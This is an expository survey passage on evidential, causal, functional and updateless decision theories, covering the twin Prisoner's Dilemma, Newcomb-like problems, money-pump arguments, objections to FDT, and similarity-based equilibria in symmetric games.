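Lewis held that the dominance argument settles the matter even when the players are certain that they will decide alike.

Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis's own observations about replicas make a strong case for the other side. Leslie imagines a universe in two matching halves, with a double of each person in the other half. If I throw a stone, so does my double, so I can get a bird killed over there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as real causation for guaranteeing that something gets done. A causal reasoner can agree that the double will throw a stone and still deny that this is a result of my throwing one. The two sides then agree on every prediction and disagree only about whether such a guarantee counts as a reason to act.

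Evidential reasoners often argue for one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives the usual causal reply that the predictor reserved the million for people who choose irrationally.

Lewis asked whether evidential reasoners would have to accept this answer and concluded that they would not. If a predictor announces a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational according to EDT, the announcement makes that choice excellent news for whoever makes it. EDT then recommends the choice, so the offer contradicts itself. Nobody can foreseeably get rich by violating EDT in this way. Evidential reasoners can therefore keep treating foreseeable poverty as a sign of irrationality while causal reasoners keep denying that it is one, a result Lewis calls a standoff.

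In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to give the causal side its own measure of success. In a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, not how much they end up with. A causal reasoner would say that a twin who cooperates and receives 1 has given up 1, because defecting would have brought 2. But no pair of exact copies ever produces that 2. Two copies that follow EDT will get 1 each and two that follow CDT will get 0 each, whichever side is right about rationality.

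### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects Lewis's comparison. As Badici explains, Bermúdez thinks that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma must take all four cells of the table seriously. For the dilemma to be a Newcomb problem, the players must be highly confident that they are replicas of each other. But then they can't take seriously the two cells in which one cooperates and the other defects, so they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

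Badici replies that Lewis never needed such confidence. With the standard payoffs and *p* = 0.8, EDT values cooperating at 0.6 and defecting at 0.4, but the players choose differently one time in five. All four outcomes are therefore possible, and the two theories still disagree. Bermúdez's point is stronger when the threshold is 0.9545, and strongest for exact copies. Even for copies, it mainly affects what to call the game, because they still have to choose and still get 1 each or 0 each.

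Bermúdez also argues that Newcomb's problem has only one real decision-maker, because the predictor practically knows what the player will do, merely reacts to it, and has no preferences about the outcome. The prisoners, by contrast, each respond to what they expect of the other. Badici answers that a reliable guess is not knowledge, that the player does not cause the prediction, and that a predictor prefers to be right. The last answer seems strained, because wanting to guess correctly is very different from wanting the other player's money. But Lewis's claim is about the choice each prisoner faces, and the other party's motives matter to that choice only through their effect on the probabilities. It is harder to say where those probabilities come from in a game than in Newcomb's problem, because Column's choice may depend on what Column thinks about Row.

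### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT believe that a careful evidential reasoner would defect anyway. Their argument, the *tickle defence*, is named after an imaginary tickle from which a player in Newcomb's problem can learn in advance what the predictor has done. Someone who has felt the tickle learns nothing more about the boxes from their own choice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, temperament could serve as the tickle. Suppose Row and Column grew up together and are either both trusting or both wary, with equal probability. Trusting people cooperate 90 percent of the time and wary people 10 percent, and each player decides separately. If Row knows nothing about its own temperament, its choice is good evidence of Column's. The probability that their choices match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is above the threshold, so EDT recommends cooperating.

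Now suppose Row learns by introspection that it is trusting. Column must then be trusting too, and will cooperate with probability 0.9 whichever act Row chooses. Cooperating is worth 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 to Row, and defecting is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. EDT now recommends defecting, by the same margin of 1 as CDT. Row's knowledge of its own temperament has *screened off* the correlation, which means that Row's act gives no further evidence about Column.

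Real players may not notice any such feeling. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the philosopher Ellery Eells's answer. Eells argued that whatever makes a rational person choose an act must work through their beliefs and desires. A rational person can discover those by reflection, so a "metatickle" is always available.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument by modelling how someone makes up their mind. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem leans toward whichever act currently looks better according to EDT. While the player is undecided, the choice would reveal a lot about the prediction, so one-boxing looks better and the player leans that way. As the player grows surer of one-boxing, the choice reveals less, until two-boxing looks better and the player leans back toward it. Deliberation gets stuck at a point in between.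 A player who starts close to two-boxing will end up there, but many others will not.

Huttegger changes one assumption about deliberation and obtains models in which evidential reasoners reach the causal answer. But Huttegger grants that evidential and causal theories still conflict when people doubt that their deliberation will fully control what they do.

An author can also rule out the defence by stipulation. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 90 percent of the time whatever course the player's deliberation took, so introspection cannot screen off the correlation between choice and prediction. The defence also has trouble with exact copies, which share both their temperament and every later step of their reasoning. Until Row decides, it does not know how that reasoning ends, and its choice will reveal this about both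 of them. The defence works best for people who share a background but decide independently.

### How common are such cases?

Lewis ended the 1979 paper by remarking that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so people can't dismiss Newcomb's problem as unrealistic. Nate Soares, a co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, goes further and considers Newcomb-like problems ubiquitous in social life. According to DiGiovanni, who disputes this, Soares reasons that people constantly leak information about how they make decisions, and that others act on it. For example, a person's trustworthiness affects both whether they will betray a partner and the fleeting expressions the partner uses to judge them.

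DiGiovanni is sympathetic to one-boxing, so the two disagree here about facts more than about rationality. DiGiovanni counts a case as Newcomb-like only if the non-causal link is strong enough to affect what one should do, and thinks the tickle defence rules out most everyday examples. Seriously *considering* a betrayal produces the telltale expression, so someone who already knows how trustworthy they are and what they have been thinking about learns nothing more about their face from the final act. Keeping a straight face at poker is an ordinary causal skill.

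Soares and DiGiovanni agree that a job candidate should resolve before the interview to be bold, because the resolution produces a confident manner. Soares argues that a causal reasoner who does this must then stop reasoning causally during the interview. DiGiovanni replies that a commitment removes the timid options, so causal reasoning can no longer lead the candidate to choose one. Without a resolution, acting boldly just because boldness correlates with success does not help, since the correlation holds only for candidates who are bold for the usual reasons.

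DiGiovanni's answer relies on people being able to bind themselves, but a resolution they can abandon in the interview room does not remove any options. In the comments on DiGiovanni's essay, Chris Leong raises the related concern that trying to look like someone who won't give in is not the same as being one. DiGiovanni responds that being such a person is a habit people cultivate over time, and that it causes others to react to them differently.

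DiGiovanni's argument is stronger overall. In each of Soares's examples, someone reads a signal, so a causal path runs from the agent's character or plans to the other person's response. Similar agents who choose without any contact have no such path between them, and neither writer shows that these cases are impossible. But the agents must be similar enough to pass the threshold, and their similarity must persist given whatever they know about themselves. Few pairs of people are likely to meet both conditions, but copies of the same software could easily do so.

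### Can others make money from causal reasoners?

Causal reasoners can excuse their low winnings in Newcomb's problem by saying that they never had access to the million. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore look for a case in which a causal reasoner could walk away without loss but chooses to pay.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, so whichever box the buyer takes has a 25 percent chance of containing the money. Buying is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, and an evidential reasoner declines.

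A causal reasoner treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. The seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so at least one contains money. The buyer must therefore think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Buying that box seems to give an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends it. Once the buyer has paid, the choice becomes evidence that the box is probably empty, and the buyer regrets the purchase.

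The loss becomes certain if the seller, after making her prediction, offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that a causal reasoner will buy on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20, even though refusing both the cancellation and the sale would cost nothing.

The buyer can avoid being predicted better than chance by tossing a coin to choose a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT does not require anyone to toss coins, and that a seller could watch for a coin and empty the boxes on seeing one. They add that if the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who knows its code can predict it perfectly.

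*Escaping the Cycle* answers on behalf of causal reasoners, using a similar trap. There are three boxes, and each pays $100, costs $100 or does nothing, depending on an earlier prediction. Whichever box a causal reasoner picks, an assistant can offer a swap that looks worth $60, but over many rounds the reasoner loses an average of $60 per round. Gallow admits that the usual excuse fails here, because someone who refused to swap would do better in the same environment. Gallow calls the loss an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". A series of individually rational choices may ruin a person who cannot bind their future self, just as individually rational people may ruin a society.

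This is a fair account of the Monday offer, which sets the buyer's Monday self against the Tuesday self, but it does not cover the original sale, in which the buyer makes a single choice and still expects to lose. For that case, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that causal reasoners could modify their decision rule. A buyer unsure which box is full could consider several probability estimates and judge each act by the least favorable one. This buyer would decline both boxes in the original sale. Because the modified rule respects dominance, the buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against its twin. The money argument therefore gives causal reasoners a reason to amend their theory, but they can do so without cooperating.

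Evidential reasoners can lose out too, by paying to avoid information. Gallow gives the example of a player who pays not to learn what is in the boxes, and the same can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that Row is an evidential reasoner, that Column has already chosen, and that *p* = 0.9 whether or not Row finds out what Column did. Without the information, Row cooperates and expects 0.8. With it, Row would defect whatever it learned, because its choice would no longer be evidence about Column's. Before hearing the news, Row therefore expects only 0.2 from being told, and would give up as much as 0.6 to avoid finding out.

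## Timeless, functional and updateless decision theory

An evidential reasoner cooperates with its copy because cooperating is good evidence that the copy cooperates too. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), also recommend cooperating, but for a different reason. If two players run the same procedure on the same problem, the procedure has only one output, so Row can't settle its own choice without also settling Column's.

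### Two calculators, one answer

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to compute 678 × 987. Suppose you know that both calculators work, and a reliable source has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each number a probability of one half, but you should give no probability to the Mongolian calculator showing the first and the Neptunian one the second, because both are doing the same calculation.

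An ordinary causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, gives the mismatch between the two calculators' displays a probability of one quarter, when it should be close to zero. You already know the calculators' physical state, so even a shared factory origin adds no information, and the graph treats the displays as independent. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents a fact the reasoner does not yet know, not a physical cause.

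Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent treats its own decision as the output of a computation that it has not finished. Yudkowsky's summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is that the agent should choose as though it controls that output.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the link between two systems that compute the same function. Ordinary causation is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's display would write something else if the calculator gave a different result. A coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

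### The twin dilemma on two graphs

CDT evaluates an act by cutting every arrow that leads into it, setting the act by hand, and seeing what changes further along. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing about Column changes, so Row defects. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, describes how TDT modifies the same graph:

1. Start with the background causes that lead to Row's decision and to Column's.
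2. Add a node for the output of Row's decision procedure, with an arrow to Row's decision.
3. If Column may be running the same procedure, draw an arrow from that node to Column's decision as well. Add other nodes for other procedures that Column may be running.
4. Set the output of Row's procedure to "cooperate", follow the arrows, and work out Row's expected payoff.
5. Do the same for "defect", and choose the better output.

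If Column is certainly running the same procedure as Row, cooperating gives Row a payoff of 1 and defecting gives it 0, so Row cooperates. Let *b* be the probability that Column runs Row's procedure and would therefore switch if Row's output were different. Otherwise, Column cooperates with some probability that doesn't depend on Row's output. With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 whatever Column does, but it also makes Column's cooperation more likely by *b*, which adds 2*b* to Row's expected payoff. An FDT agent therefore cooperates if *b* is above 1/2.

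Against an unrelated causal reasoner, *b* is zero. Column will defect whatever Row's procedure outputs, so Row would get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and FDT recommends defecting. As Altair notes, FDT also recommends defecting against someone who always cooperates, because Row would get 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. An FDT agent is therefore not generally trusting or kind, and two groups of FDT agents who consider each other's reasoning unrelated will both defect, just as causal reasoners do.

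MacDermott and colleagues make the contrast with CDT more precise by using *mechanised* causal graphs. These add a second layer of variables, which fix how the ordinary ones behave. Behind each player's act is that player's decision rule, and the twins' rules come from the same source code. There are two ways to draw this:

- **Physical graph:** The source code leads to Row's rule and, separately, to Column's rule. Changing Row's rule means tampering with one compiled copy of the program, which leaves the other copy alone.
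- **Logical graph:** Row's rule leads to Column's rule. Changing Row's rule means changing how the source code behaves wherever it runs.

The three theories then evaluate Row's options as follows:

- EDT: the expected payoff given that Row performs act *a*, and given what Row has observed
- CDT: the expected payoff given do(act = *a*) and what Row has observed, on the physical graph
- FDT: the expected payoff given do(rule = *r*), on the logical graph

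FDT thus differs from CDT in that it chooses a rule instead of an act, leaves out Row's observations, and uses the logical graph. Only the use of the logical graph changes the outcome in the twin dilemma. A causal reasoner that chose among rules would still defect, because changing Row's rule on the physical graph has no effect on Column's.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. FDT agents who know that they reason alike will vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten causal reasoners would stay at home unless they were already convinced that the others would vote, but a causal reasoner needs less confidence than that. If it thinks each of the other nine has an independent 50% chance of voting, the chance that all nine vote is 1 in 512. Voting then has an expected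 value of about $1,953, nearly twice its cost. The game is a ten-player Stag Hunt, so CDT agents may all vote, but CDT doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Correlation without shared reasoning

EDT and FDT agree about exact copies, but they can disagree when something other than shared reasoning links two events. Altair's example is the parasite *Toxoplasma*. Suppose that it makes people fond of cats and sometimes makes them ill, while cats themselves are harmless. Suppose also that illness lowers utility by 100 units, adoring cats raises it by 1, and cat lovers are 5 percentage points more likely to be ill. A naive evidential reasoner will avoid cats, because adoring them is evidence of an expected loss of 5 units, which outweighs the pleasure. An agent following CDT, TDT or FDT will enjoy the cats, because whether it is infected does not depend on its decision.

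The trusting and wary players who grew up together are in a similar position. Their choices usually match, but an FDT agent will defect if upbringing is the only link between them, because a different output from Row's procedure would not change how Column was raised. However likely the choices are to match, FDT recommends cooperation only if they match because Column's choice depends on the same reasoning as Row's.

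Defenders of EDT can answer such examples with the tickle defence, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend that philosophers abandon a standard medical case of this kind. They prefer an example in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: when there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or when there are termites and the homeowner will not.

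Once the letter arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential reasoner pays. But the house either had termites or didn't before the letter was written, and people who refuse to pay have termites no more often than people who pay. People who pay get the letter when their houses are sound and lose $1,000 each time, while those who refuse get it only when they have termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

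An evidential reasoner can avoid this loss by evaluating rules before it sees the letter. Having a rule of paying gives no evidence about termites, so the reasoner rejects that rule. MacDermott and colleagues think this *updateless* version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They find that the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined.

### Choosing before the facts are known

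Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate updatelessness with a rescue case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies 99 percent of the time. A passenger who follows CDT or EDT would have no reason to pay once in the city. The passenger knows this in advance, so they can't honestly promise to pay and probably get left behind. An updateless passenger pays after arriving, because following a rule of paying makes the driver likely to believe the promise and give them the lift.

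In *counterfactual mugging*, the agent is asked to pay without having been rescued. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for the $100. You must decide whether to pay after the predictor has explained these rules and told you that the coin landed tails.

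Paying now costs $100 and brings you nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. But if the predictor is always right, the expected value of a rule of paying was 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, while a rule of refusing was worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays. A causal reasoner who knew about the game early enough would also commit to paying, so the theories disagree only about someone who made no commitment and has already lost the toss.

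According to MacDermott and colleagues, to act as it would have committed to act, an agent must choose among policies and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Choosing among policies doesn't help on its own, because an agent that has already updated on a coin landing tails will judge every policy by how it does on tails. Soares and Fallenstein likewise treat choosing policies and reasoning about logical links as two separate advances on the older theories.

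Updatelessness makes no difference in a game where the players learn nothing before they choose, such as the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. It matters in a game where a player learns that it is ahead before it chooses. Suppose Row and Column are copies of one program, each working for a different owner, and a coin toss will give one a decisive lead. The leader can seize everything, which gives it 10 and the other player nothing, or share, which gives each player 6. The player who is behind has no choice.

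Before the toss, both would agree to share, because they would get 6 each for certain instead of 5 on average. If the coin then puts Row ahead, CDT recommends seizing, because 10 is more than 6. EDT also recommends seizing, because Row knows that it is ahead and Column has no decision left for Row's act to be evidence about. An FDT agent shares, because it still evaluates its rule from before the toss, when it could have fallen behind, and Column follows the same rule.

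What about a causal reasoner that chooses its rule before the toss but can't sign a contract? It treats Column's rule as fixed, so it faces this table of average payoffs:

| | Column would share | Column would seize |
|---|---|---|
| **Row would share** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **Row would seize** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between rules, and seizing dominates. Sharing without a contract therefore requires updatelessness and a link between the players' rules. The link must also be fairly strong. Adopting a rule of sharing lowers Row's average payoff by 2, and Column's sharing raises it by 3, so an FDT agent shares only if *b* is above 2/3. Players whose rules aren't linked would need an enforceable contract, which causal reasoners would also sign if they could do so before the toss.

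For exact copies, the theories compare as follows:

| | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Row in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | defect | refuse | seize |
| **EDT** | cooperate | refuse | seize |
| **Updateless CDT** | defect | pay | seize |
| **Updateless EDT** | cooperate | pay | share |
| **FDT** | cooperate | pay | share |

### Should anyone honour a bet they have already lost?

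Many philosophers find the updateless recommendations absurd. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) draws its objections partly from a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is a good enough predictor, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks that reason is irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

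FDT recommends refusing blackmail only if the blackmailer predicts refusals accurately enough. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, the blackmailer wants $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. Someone who always pays loses $1,000, while someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. Refusing is therefore the better rule only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a thousand times. If ruin also costs $1,000,000 in Schwarz's example, the blackmailer would have to be wrong less than once in a million times, and few real blackmailers can predict people that well.

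MacAskill (2019) pushes the same objection further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which describes two open boxes, one of which you must take. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. FDT recommends taking Left, although you can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement of rationality, that someone who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome.

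Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that the problem's description makes it almost impossible for someone who would take Left to see a bomb there. At those odds, a rule of taking Left saves $100 nearly every time and is fatal once in a trillion trillion times. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who complains about losing an excellent bet. The comparison explains why the rule is good, but a gambler usually can't withdraw the stake after seeing the dice, while the person facing the bomb can still take Right.

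Another commenter sees a problem with applying the theory to people. If the predictor ran a simulation that also saw a bomb, you can't be sure you are not the simulation. Someone who cares only about themselves would still take Right, because the choice matters to them only if they are real. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking one person in them as "me".

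Both sides also claim that their agents do better. Schwarz points out that among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow CDT lose less. Yudkowsky and Soares instead count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems, where the result depends only on what the agent does in that problem. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and they admit that simple cases cause trouble, such as a game that punishes everyone who acts like a copy of a certain FDT agent and so always punishes that agent.

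Schwarz gives an example where FDT seems to make people worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks that his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if miserable. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. One commenter objects that the story requires an endless line of such fathers and so contradicts itself. Schwarz answers that the example only requires that the father probably reasoned this way, and he sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

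MacAskill thinks causal theorists can accept most of what is attractive about FDT by evaluating dispositions as well as acts. It may be best to be disposed to cooperate, if others can tell, even though defecting is still the correct act. Schwarz would instead keep the causal decision rule and change the agent's payoffs, by building an agent that cares about others or is too proud to give in to threats. He suggests that evolution could have favored such agents.

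Predicting behavior depends less on who is right about the bomb than on whether agents stick to FDT when it is tested. Schwarz agrees that people known to follow FDT are less likely to be blackmailed. But they must still refuse when a threat does arrive, and an agent that only endorses refusing beforehand may give in, just as Row may seize everything once it has the lead.

### What if the procedure had a different output?

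FDT requires Row to ask what would happen if its procedure were to output "defect". If the procedure in fact outputs "cooperate", this is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossibles*, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies a graph of the logical links, and they do not know how an agent could work out that graph from experience.

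A causal reasoner could in principle learn the effects of its acts by experiment, for example by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to run the corresponding experiment on logical links. FDT agents therefore can't learn what they need to know, even in principle, without something like a formal theory of logical causation.

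Schwarz raises three more specific worries:

- In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If FDT outputs "cooperate", then supposing that it outputs "defect" implies that Column defects, but also that Column cooperates.
- The agent's probabilities may stop making sense. It would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.
- It is unclear how far the supposition extends. If the procedure had a different output in this game, would it also have a different output in other games?

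MacAskill adds that a world with different arithmetic would presumably have different laws of physics, and might contain no atoms, let alone a twin.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that an FDT agent needs only a narrow kind of counterpossible, about how others' choices or predictions would differ. This is a partial answer. Row doesn't know its output while it is deliberating, so its uncertainty is like a mathematician's, but Row can be unsure whether a statement is true without knowing what would follow if it were false.

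Demski agrees that the difficulty is serious and would count it as damning if another approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. He argues that physics is mathematics, so a causal reasoner's suppositions about physical events must ultimately be mathematical ones too. EDT also runs into trouble when the agent is a program that can prove what it will do. Schwarz disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's related claim that causal reasoners must imagine impossible situations too. He says that when a causal reasoner imagines taking one box, it can imagine its procedure recommending one box, so it need not imagine anything impossible.

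Some researchers have tried to define the missing suppositions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) discusses one method based on graphs and another that searches for proofs. Demski cites a toy version of UDT in which the agent treats an act as possible on the basis of what it can prove, and says that existing tools for uncertainty about logic have produced something closer to EDT. This gap in the theory matters little for exact copies in a small game, because it is clear which two choices have to change together, but FDT may give no definite answer for players who are only roughly alike.

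### When do two procedures count as one?

Two copies of a program may choose differently if they receive different information. Yudkowsky distinguishes an *algorithm*, such as "multiply by three", from a *computation*, which is an algorithm together with its inputs. Only a computation must always have the same output. Even telling one copy that it is Row and the other that it is Column gives them different inputs, so identical code guarantees identical choices only if such differences don't affect the result.

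MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which computation a machine is running. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The calculator is doing the same arithmetic as ours if the foreign convention is to mark positive numbers with a minus sign, but a different computation if the sign means what it does here. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as you depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so FDT's advice does too.

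Demski accepts that this is a challenge, but thinks we need facts about computation for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. The example is also less of a problem for two runs of one program in one game, because the payoffs determine what each output means. If "cooperate" means giving up 1 so that the other player gains 2, a difference in notation can't turn it into "defect".

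A more practical problem for FDT is that people can predict one another without copying one another's reasoning. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. Under FDT, this seems to count as mere correlation, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes, although one-boxing was meant to be one of its main attractions. Demski is willing to accept that result when the predictor's methods are so weak, but suggests that a partial link may remain. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they all read, one of them choosing differently might mean that the rest of that tenth would too.

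MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would change suddenly as a physical process gradually became more like a predictor. Demski replies that every theory based on expected value has such tipping points. With a graded measure like *b*, the expected payoffs change smoothly but the choice switches abruptly, at *b* = 1/2 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. But none of these theories provides a way to calculate *b* for two rival governments, each with its own advisers and information.

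Even knowing *b* would not settle every game. Demski considers UDT well defined and optimal when a single agent faces a fixed set of chances, but says this does not cover games with several players. In those games, Row's best rule depends on Column's rule, which may depend on what Column expects of Row. If the two are not copies, each may try to fix its rule early and leave the other to adapt, which causes trouble in bargaining.

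## Equilibrium when players are partly alike

To apply a decision rule, Row needs an estimate of Column's likely behavior. To predict what both players will do, we also have to check that neither would prefer a different choice, given how the other reasons. Nash's test changes one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed, so it leaves out the links between choices that matter in EDT and FDT. Several researchers have proposed tests that include these links.

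### Letting the other player follow

Kundu and colleagues define their test for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and swapping their positions changes nothing. Suppose both players use the same strategy, and Row considers switching to another. Column makes the same switch with probability *b*, the similarity between the players, and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The shared strategy is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no switch would raise Row's expected payoff.

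Write u(*x*, *y*) for the payoff from playing *x* against *y*. A shared strategy *s* passes the test if, for every alternative *t*:

u(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* × u(*t*, *t*) + (1 − *b*) × u(*t*, *s*)

At *b* = 0, Column never follows, so the test is the same as Nash's. At *b* = 1, Column always follows, so Row only has to check whether another common strategy would give a higher payoff. Exact copies therefore play the best common strategy, which may be random. For example, if two copies win a prize only by choosing different doors, each should toss a coin, and they will win half the time.

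In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's options are:

- Switch from mutual defection to cooperating: *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1, compared with 0 for staying
- Switch from mutual cooperation to defecting: *b* × 0 + (1 − *b*) × 2 = 2 − 2*b*, compared with 1 for staying

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when *b* is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when *b* is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, any strategy is an equilibrium if both players use it. An FDT agent switches from defecting to cooperating at the same value.

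EDT's threshold, a matching probability of *p* = 3/4, is the same condition on a different scale. Suppose Column follows Row with probability *b* and otherwise tosses a coin. The coin toss matches Row's choice half the time, so *p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)/2 = (1 + *b*)/2, and *b* = 1/2 gives *p* = 3/4. If Column instead defects whenever it does not follow Row, it always matches a defecting Row and matches a cooperating Row with probability *b*. These two probabilities still average (1 + *b*)/2, so the threshold stays the same.

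Lewis's general formula also applies, so *b* must be greater than *r*, the ratio of what a player gives up by cooperating to what they gain from the other player's cooperation. If Row still gives up 1 but gains 5 when Column cooperates, a similarity just above 1/5 is enough.

### The Stag Hunt and Chicken

Similarity can remove the worse equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. If both players hunt hare, each gets 3. If Row switches to stag, it gets 4 if Column follows and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4*b*. Both players hunting hare therefore stops being an equilibrium when *b* is above 3/4, while both hunting stag is an equilibrium at every *b*.

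In Chicken, the equilibrium changes gradually. Kundu and colleagues use the same payoffs as in the table given earlier, and find that each driver goes straight with probability (1 − *b*)/(10 × (1 + *b*)):

| Similarity *b* | Chance that a driver goes straight | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 1 in 900 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1 in 36,100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unless they are exact copies, the drivers never yield with certainty. If both did, Row could gain by going straight with a small probability ε. The gain is proportional to ε, but the risk that both go straight is proportional to ε², which is far smaller.

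The test applies only to strategies that both players share, so it cannot select the equilibria in which one driver yields and the other goes straight. This seriously limits its use in predicting standoffs, which often end with one side backing down.

### Why the guarantee weakens in larger groups

With more than two players, Kundu and colleagues assume that each of the others joins Row's switch independently. In a group of *n* players with equal similarities, everyone joins with probability *b*^(*n*−1). Let *R* be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs a player can get. If Row switches to the best common strategy and everyone joins, Row gets the payoff of that strategy. If anyone fails to join, Row gets at most *R* less. An equilibrium must pay Row at least as much as this switch would, so it can fall short of the best common strategy by at most:

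*R* × (1 − *b*^(*n*−1))

At *b* = 0.9, the guarantee weakens quickly:

| Players | Largest possible shortfall, as a share of *R* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 6 | 41% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 8 | 52% |
| 9 | 57% |
| 10 | 61% |

Ten players would need a similarity of about 0.988 to keep the shortfall within a tenth of *R*.

These figures are worst cases, and players may do much better. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, *R* is 3, so at *b* = 0.9 the formula guarantees each player only 0.7, although they cooperate and get 1. The formula also understates what players get in a *public goods game*, in which each player can put 1 into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally. Everyone contributes if *b* is above 1/2 with three players or about 0.63 with ten, and the threshold never exceeds 2/3 for any number of players. Each extra contribution benefits Row even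 if some players do not contribute.

The result also depends on the assumption that players join independently. Suppose instead there is a 90 percent chance that all nine other players run Row's program and a 10 percent chance that none of them would follow Row. The chance that all nine join is then 0.9 instead of 0.39, and the guarantee is as strong as with two players. A group of agents built on one underlying model might be closer to this case.

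When players' similarities are unequal, universal contribution and universal refusal can both fail to be equilibria. In the three-player public goods game, universal contribution is an equilibrium only if each player's similarities to the other two add up to at least 1. Suppose two players are exact copies, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the third. The third player's similarities add up to only 0.4, so it would stop contributing. But if nobody contributed, either copy would gain by starting, because the other copy would start too.

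### Games without an equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and acts has an equilibrium, if players can use mixed strategies. Kundu and colleagues show that a *b*-similarity equilibrium may not exist when *b* is strictly between 0 and 1.

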